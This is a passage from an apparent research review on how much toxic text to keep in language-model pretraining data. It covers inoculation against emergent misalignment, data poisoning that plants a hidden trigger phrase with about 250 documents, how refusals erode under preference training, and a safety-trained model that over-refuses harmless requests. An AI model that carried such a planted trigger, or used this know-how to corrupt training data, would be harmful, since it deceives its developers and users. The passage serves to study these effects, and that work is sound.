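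Two changes to the training data weakened these triggers. When GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong answers it had written itself, repeating the inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent when another model had written the training answers. When DeepSeek-V3.1's training data included the reasoning behind each wrong answer, the rate was 3.1 per cent, compared with 18.4 per cent in an earlier run on answers written without reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues think this may help explain why inoculation works well at Anthropic, which uses it in training Claude. Reinforcement learning there trains the model on its own reasoning and answers, and inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent.

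These experiments fine-tuned finished assistants, so they don't show that harmful text in pretraining has the same effect. But a pretraining corpus is also mostly harmless text mixed with some harmful text, which often has its own format and slang. So a model might behave well in ordinary conversation and badly in something that looks like a 4chan thread. Testing for this requires prompts that resemble the harmful documents, and these are easier to write if the developer has kept a record of those documents.

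### Who controls the label

Every method in this group makes the unwanted behaviour depend on a condition that a user may be able to supply. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that their toxic label can be used to produce toxic text. A company can block that label on its own servers, but not once people have downloaded the weights. Masking has an advantage because it creates no label to reverse and does not directly train the model to write the flagged words. Nobody appears to have tested how quickly hostile fine-tuning would teach a masked model to write them.

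When the classifier flags a harmless sentence by mistake, the unlikelihood loss trains the model to avoid that sentence, while masking only stops the model from learning to predict it. Wang and colleagues applied the unlikelihood loss only to sentences that scored above 0.99, and even then the model predicted harmless Reddit text worse than the masked model did (a perplexity of 17.9 against 17.1). Under either method, mistaken flags could affect some groups more than others, given the biases that Stranisci and colleagues found in common filters.

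Accurately labelling individual words would not be enough to keep a model from learning hazardous knowledge. In the experiment with invented authors, the masked model learned facts about people whose names it rarely wrote. Similarly, a model that read about a pathogen with only the dangerous terms masked might learn the procedure from the surrounding sentences and describe it in other words. To prevent this, a developer would have to mask the explanation too, and the model would then learn little more about the subject than if the document had been filtered out.

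## How much harmful text is too much, and how trial runs can find out

A developer who keeps some harmful text, with or without labels, has to decide how much to keep. In the 4chan experiment, toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan posts made up 10 per cent of the training text, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right figure for their own models by experiment. Even when the share is right, a corpus can repeat a few harmful documents too often or take all its examples from one narrow source.

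Suppose a developer wants 1 per cent of a trillion-token corpus to be toxic, which is 10 billion tokens, but has only 100 million tokens of toxic posts, all from one forum. Each post would have to appear 100 times. The large share might make the model ruder by default, the repetition might make it memorise particular posts, and the single source might lead it to identify abuse by the forum's slang. Cutting the share to 0.1 per cent would reduce the repetition to 10 times but would not stop the model from relying on the slang.

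### How few examples can teach a behaviour

Experiments on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in someone else's training data, give the clearest evidence that small amounts of harmful text matter. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, at most 100 of them harmful. In one version, the harmless examples were passages from books and the harmful ones were helpful answers to dangerous requests.

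After five passes through this data, larger models had generally learned more of the harmful behaviour than smaller ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model ten times the size of another learned about 0.15 more. In the Gemma 2 series, larger models probably learned less, so size alone doesn't determine how a model will respond. Because every training set had the same total size, the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of harmful examples from the effect of their share.

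*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters more. The researchers pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make a model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens. The number also mattered much more than the share when the researchers planted examples in fine-tuning data.

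This agrees with Merullo and colleagues' finding that, for facts, a good linear rule appeared after a certain number of co-occurrences, regardless of how much other text the model had seen.

### Why 250 insults don't make a model rude

In the poisoning experiment, the trigger phrase appeared only in the planted documents, and gibberish followed it every time. Pretraining pushes a model to match the frequencies in its data within each context, so adding clean text that never contained the phrase could not change what the model learned to produce after it. The experiment therefore does not show that 250 abusive posts can make a large model abusive.

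Abusive text mixed in without a trigger phrase appears in the same contexts as polite text, so the model learns from both. Suppose that a corpus contains 250 rude replies to a greeting and a million polite ones. The model's best estimate of the chance of a rude reply is then 0.025 per cent, and another million polite replies would halve it. For default behaviour in common situations, the share of abusive text should therefore matter more than the number of abusive documents. Consistent with this, Souly and colleagues' models wrote normally when the trigger phrase was absent. Web corpora also already contain far more than 250 toxic documents. The 0.2 per cent that Meta's classifier found in Llama 2's data is over a thousand times the share of planted documents in the training data of the largest poisoned model.

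The poisoning results show that a model may still behave badly in a rare context even if harmful text makes up only a small share of its training data. This could happen with text laid out like a forum thread, for example, if nearly everything the model has seen in that layout is abusive.

Training on clean text afterwards may help a little. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining a poisoned model on clean data, the planted behaviour slowly weakened. The rate varied between three versions of the experiment, and they could not establish why.

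### Repeating the same documents

Repetition has a separate cost, which researchers have measured mainly on harmless text. A simple formula treats the k-th pass over n tokens as worth nδ^(k−1) fresh tokens, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. The value of endless repetition is then

n(1 + δ + δ² + …) = n/(1 − δ)

With δ = 0.9, 100 million tokens could never be worth more than a billion fresh ones, however often they were repeated. This calculation leaves out the harm reported in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), where the error began to rise instead of levelling off when researchers repeated a set of documents too many times. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes the same fall and rise for small specialist collections, and models it with one curve for the error on the training text and another for the gap between training error and error on new text. According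 to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), the penalty grows more than proportionally with the number of repeats, and also grows with the size of the model relative to the amount of distinct text.

In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) kept the share of repeated text fixed and varied how many times it was repeated. In every model, 90 per cent of the tokens were fresh educational web text and 10 per cent came from a pool that the model saw R times, with a smaller pool for higher values of R.

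Intermediate values of R did the most harm. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was about 155 repeats of a pool of 4.5 million tokens. That model predicted new text only as well as one trained without repetition using two-thirds of the computing power. For the smallest model, with 34 million parameters, the worst case was about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens, which was equivalent to losing 19 per cent of its computing power. Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a simple linear regression with duplicated data, so it doesn't depend on anything specific to language models. They suggest that when a learner has limited capacity, fitting the repeated examples better makes it perform worse on everything else. A tiny pool probably takes up little capacity even when the model has memorised it, and a large pool repeated a few times is nearly as good as fresh text.

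If their trend continued beyond the sizes they tested, the worst case for a model with a billion parameters would be about 50 repeats. They warn that the formula must break down for very large models, but the trend is a problem for anyone who plans to repeat a small archive of abuse many times. At a share of 1 per cent, the forum posts in the example above would appear 100 times each. Earlier work cited by Chudnovsky and colleagues found that about four passes over a whole corpus did almost no harm, but four passes over 100 million tokens would make up only 0.04 per cent of a trillion. A developer with little varied material may therefore reach the limit on repetition long before the harmful text makes up a large enough share to affect the model's behaviour.

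None of these experiments repeated harmful text or measured behaviour. Repeating abusive text in the training data could do more damage than the prediction error suggests if the model recites particular slurs, or less if the developer only needs the model to recognise them.

### One source for a whole behaviour

Bowen and colleagues also tested the effect of one-sided data when no attacker is involved. They imagined a company that wants a politically balanced model for editing news but collects articles that lean one way on some issues. To imitate this, they mixed passages from books with up to 100 answers about Joe Biden in the style of a Fox News personality. The models became biased against Biden, and larger models again learned more of the bias.

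As with a trigger phrase, the share that matters is the share within a particular context. Political commentary was a tiny part of the training set, but 100 per cent of it took one side. The 4chan experiment likewise used posts from a single forum to represent all toxic text.

*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), warns in general terms that too much weight on narrow or biased sources may complicate later safety training, but does not measure this effect. Researchers could test it directly with only two small models, training both on the same amount of toxic text, taken from a single forum for one model and from ten different places for the other. They could then try to detoxify both models on abuse from an eleventh place.

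### The last stretch of pretraining

Harmful text is also added at a particular point in training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a version of OLMo-2-1B that had trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on a different kind of text for another 500 million tokens, about 1 per cent of the earlier amount. One copy received ordinary web pages, and another received safety text, which presented harmful requests and unsafe draft answers together with criticism or corrections. All six then had the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation (DPO).

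After fine-tuning, the web copy and the safety copy refused harmful requests about equally often. The DPO stage then rewarded helpfulness and did nothing to protect refusals, so the web copy's refusal rate fell by 32 points and the safety copy's by 24. When the researchers instead used reinforcement learning to train both copies on arithmetic problems, the rates fell by 17 and 6 points. A copy trained on discussions of how AI should behave got no consistent protection, although its text contained more explicit refusals than the safety text did.

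The order of the training text mattered a great deal. Two further copies were trained on the same safety text and web text, but in opposite orders. The table shows how many points refusal fell for each copy during DPO, measured on three sets of harmful requests.

| Test | Safety text last | Safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest | 34.8 | 50.7 |

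The protection had drawbacks, as the safety copy also refused more harmless requests and scored about 0.9 points lower on general ability. A classifier that judged harm found at most a weak difference between the safety copy's answers and the web copy's. So the safety text did more to make the model keep refusing in general than to improve its judgement.

Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens to versions of the model at three stages of its training, and the effect shrank as those tokens became a smaller share of the total. The protection was 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens, 3.0 after 504 billion and 0.5 after 4 trillion. The number of safety documents was the same each time, so the share seems to have mattered here, unlike in the poisoning experiments. One possible reason is that a trigger phrase has a context to itself, while a general readiness to refuse competes with everything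 else the model has learned. The later versions had also already been trained for longer, which could account for some of the decline.

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) gives further evidence that text seen late in training has more influence on a model. The researchers added faint numerical marks to some of the training data, and the marks added late in pretraining left traces that were easier to detect in the finished model.

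None of the six copies trained on raw abuse, so the study doesn't show how much damage uncorrected harmful text would do in the same position. The lasting harm that Tice and colleagues saw from late documents about misaligned AI suggests the damage could be considerable.

### A corpus as a recipe

Choosing a dose by trial runs is a problem in experimental design. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, point out that it has the same structure as developing a recipe, which statisticians have studied since the 1950s. The shares of the ingredients cannot be negative and must add up to one, so raising one share leaves less for the others. The possible mixtures form a simplex, which is a line segment for two ingredients and a triangle for three, with the pure ingredients at the corners.

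To describe how a result Y depends on the shares x₁, x₂ and so on, Mao and Du use polynomials that the statistician Henry Scheffé introduced for this purpose. The second-order version is

Y = Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

where the second sum runs over every pair of ingredients. It needs no constant term, because a constant c is the same as c(x₁ + x₂ + …). The coefficient βᵢ is the predicted result for a corpus made entirely of ingredient i, and βᵢⱼ measures how far a mixture of i and j departs from the weighted average of the two.

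The exposure argument is a claim about that second kind of coefficient. Let ingredient 1 be clean text and ingredient 2 toxic text, and let Y be the model's toxicity after post-training. If the toxic share is p, then

Y = β₁(1 − p) + β₂p + β₁₂p(1 − p)

The slope of this curve at p = 0 is β₂ − β₁ + β₁₂. Adding a little toxic text therefore helps only if β₁₂ is negative and larger in magnitude than β₂ − β₁, the amount by which a purely toxic corpus is worse than a clean one.

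Mao and Du found strong interactions of this kind for ordinary text. They reanalysed 512 tiny models with a million parameters each, all trained on a billion tokens but with different mixtures of 17 sources. Scientific papers looked like poor training data on their own but good training data when combined with general web text. The coefficient for that pair was −2.62, so the predicted error for an even mixture was 2.62 × ¼ = 0.66 lower than the average of the predicted errors for the two sources alone.

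They then asked which mixtures the trial models should have used. An I-optimal design, which minimises the average variance of the predictions, gave most ingredients in each run a share of 0 and most of the others a share near 0.5 or 1. With two ingredients, this happens because the curve above is a quadratic in p, and the I-optimal design for that curve trains a quarter of the models on each pure ingredient and half on an even mixture.

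Randomly chosen mixtures had about 13 times the average prediction variance of the optimal design. The practical gain was smaller, because ranking mixtures takes less precision than predicting their exact results. In a simulation, the optimal design ranked mixtures as well as the original 512 runs did, using about 25 per cent fewer runs. Mao and Du generated the simulated results from their own fitted polynomial, which favours a design made for that polynomial. They say the saving may not carry over to other cases.

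For harmful text, such extremes belong in small disposable models, not in the one that people will use.

Pure 4chan is probably too extreme even for a trial, since a model trained on nothing else would reveal little about the difference between 2 and 5 per cent. It makes more sense to limit the range, for example to doses from 0 to 25 per cent. With 12 models, the I-optimal design for a quadratic then has three models at 0, six at 12.5 per cent and three at 25. Li and colleagues instead trained two at each of six evenly spaced doses, which was a good choice. If the true curve is a quadratic, the average variance of predictions from their design is only about 12 per cent higher, and their design can also reveal other shapes.

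A bigger improvement would be to add a third ingredient. The 4chan experiment left open whether the benefit came from toxic posts or from forum conversation in general, and the same number of models could have addressed this. Six mixtures, with two models each, are enough to estimate all six coefficients of a second-order polynomial in three ingredients:

| Clean web text | Harmless forum posts | Toxic forum posts |
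|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 87.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 87.5% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 75% | 0% | 25% |

A seventh mixture in the middle would help to check whether the polynomial has the right shape.

### An example with published scores

Li and colleagues did not fit a curve to their results, but anyone can do so from the scores they published. After DPO, toxicity on the ToxiGen test fell from 38.9 with no 4chan text to 26.9 at a dose of 15 per cent, then rose to 29.3 at 20 per cent. The least-squares quadratic through all five published scores, with the dose p in per cent, is

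toxicity = 39.5 − 1.70p + 0.0592p²

The curve is lowest where its slope is zero, at p = 1.70/(2 × 0.0592), or about 14.4 per cent. The same calculation for the other test, Real Toxicity Prompts, gives 13.7 per cent. With steering, by contrast, the best dose tested was 10 per cent.

This suggests that the best share of harmful text depends on how the developer will control the model later, but five data points are too few to establish this. Leaving out one ToxiGen score at a time moves the minimum to between 13.6 and 17.2 per cent. The researchers also tested steering only at multiples of 5 per cent, so the true minimum with steering could be a few percentage points either side of 10 per cent.

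The curve is also very flat near the bottom. Any dose between about 10.3 and 18.5 per cent gives a predicted score within one point of the minimum, so the exact location of the minimum matters little in practice. A developer who sets a target first, as Bombois and colleagues do for factory experiments, would choose a much lower dose. For a target toxicity score of 30, the curve gives a dose of 7.5 per cent. Since many 4chan posts aren't toxic, toxic text would probably make up less than 3 per cent of the training data at that dose.

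The fitted curve cannot be trusted outside the range of the data. In Scheffé's form, its coefficients are β₁ = 39, β₂ = 461 and β₁₂ = −592. The coefficient β₂ is the predicted toxicity of a model trained only on 4chan, but the toxicity scale stops at 100. Using the curve for a dose of 0.1 per cent in a corpus of trillions of tokens would be just as unwise, since even that tiny share would contain an enormous number of toxic documents.

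Researchers need runs of different lengths to tell whether the number of harmful tokens matters or their share of the training data. A model trained on 20 billion tokens, 1 per cent of them harmful, sees 200 million harmful tokens, and so does one trained on 40 billion tokens, 0.5 per cent of them harmful. If those two models are equally easy to control, the number matters. If the first model instead resembles one trained on 40 billion tokens, 1 per cent of them harmful, the share matters. Models trained for both lengths without harmful text would show how much of the difference comes from longer training alone.

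### Whether small models predict large ones

All of this assumes that a mixture that works well in small models will also work well in the full one. This is often true for prediction error. Mao and Du's polynomial, fitted to million-parameter models, ranked 64 mixtures for billion-parameter models almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.975). But Chen, Miao and colleagues' survey lists limited transfer between models and between objectives among the field's main open problems, and two studies show that small trials can easily mislead.

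One cause is the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 23 ways of preparing a corpus. A slight increase in the learning rate was enough to reverse which of two versions of the same corpus looked better. Training the small models at a far lower rate than usual fixed the problem, and their rankings then correlated above 0.95 with those of carefully tuned billion-parameter models. This remedy may not suit experiments on control, because a model trained at such a low rate learns little and may not pick up the behaviour the experiment is meant to steer.

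The other cause is repetition. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, mixed a small collection of good Wikipedia articles with a large supply of web text and looked for the best shares. In a short trial the model sees the small collection only a few times, so a large share of it looks harmless. In the full run the same share means many more repeats. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, a trial one-sixteenth as long as the full run missed the best share by 85 percentage points. The remedy, which Reflection also uses, is to shrink the collection along with the run. If T is the number of training tokens, h the share and n the size of the collection, the number of repeats in a run shortened by a factor of S is

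(T/S) × h / (n/S) = Th/n

which is the same as in the full run. With this change, the trial missed by only 10 points. In the smallest models, with 30 million parameters, a single matched trial did worse than an unmatched one, so the method isn't a cure for trials that are too small. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that the best number of repeats depends on the size of the model even when the share stays the same.

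Harmful text makes this harder, because a short trial can't match the full run's share of harmful text, number of repeats and variety of examples all at once. In a trillion-token run, 100 million tokens of toxic posts repeated 100 times would make up 1 per cent of the text. A trial one-hundredth as long can keep both the share and the repeats the same only if the posts are cut to 1 million tokens. The trial model then sees a hundredth as many different insults. If control depends on the number of distinct examples, the trial will make exposure look less useful than it would be in the full run. Keeping all the posts would preserve their variety but show each one only once, which would make exposure look safer than it would be in the full run.

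There is much less evidence about whether rankings for behaviour carry over from small models to large ones. The existing evidence suggests that effect sizes, at least, do not. Larger models learned more from the same harmful examples in most of the model series Bowen and colleagues tested, and Minder and colleagues' reflections reduced risky choices by about 2 points in their smaller models and 18 in their larger ones. A developer who had tried only the smaller models might have dropped the method. If larger models also need fewer examples to represent a behaviour clearly, the best amount of harmful text would fall as models grow, and trials on a series of small models would overestimate it.

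A proper answer would require a collection of models like *DataDecide* (2025), which has 1,050 models built to test how well small runs predict the performance of larger ones on standard tasks. It covers 25 ways of preparing data at 14 model sizes, with three random seeds each. A similar collection for harmful text, with six doses at four sizes and three seeds each, would need 72 models. Researchers would have to steer and post-train every model at several strengths to see whether the best dose changes with model size.

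### Several experiments in one training run

Bordt and Pawelczyk offer a way to do less training. They ran ten experiments in a single pretraining run of 210 billion tokens, which they repeated at four model sizes up to 2.7 billion parameters. Together, the experiments changed 1.8 per cent of the tokens. Five of the ten were attempts to reproduce earlier findings on subjects such as memorisation and poisoning, and all five succeeded. General ability barely changed. On 10,000 unrelated questions, the billion-parameter model scored 55.2 per cent, compared with 55.5 per cent for a version trained without the experiments.

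One experiment could affect the results of another. To check for this, the researchers took a partly trained model, trained it briefly on the data for one experiment at a time, and measured the outcomes of all the others. They found no significant interactions among their ten experiments. The check can detect interactions, since training on the answers to one set of school science questions raised the score on a related set by 6.2 points.

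The method would suit questions about the number and variety of harmful examples. A researcher could invent several dozen insults, use some of them ten times in the corpus and others a hundred or ten thousand times, and then measure how well probes detect each one and how easily steering suppresses it. A single training run would show how both results vary with the number of repetitions. The insults might still affect one another, since a model could learn a general idea of insult from the common ones and apply it to the rare ones. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise caution when experiments target similar behaviours.

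The method can't find the best overall proportion of toxic text. A model has only one general level of rudeness, and making 10 per cent of the corpus toxic would change so much of it that the other experiments would be disturbed. Finding the best proportion still requires a separate model for each one tested.

In one of the ten experiments, the researchers adjusted how often some invented facts appeared during training, rather than fixing the frequency in advance. Every thousand steps, they measured the probability the model assigned to the facts, then raised or lowered their frequency to keep that probability near a target. By the end, the model answered 25 per cent of questions about the facts correctly. A developer could control toxic text in the same way, adding it only while probes for toxicity fall short of a chosen accuracy. Probe accuracy is an imperfect target, since the 4chan model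 with the better probe results was not the easiest to detoxify. The developer would therefore also need to test steering on saved versions of the model from time to time, and stop adding toxic text once steering worked well enough.
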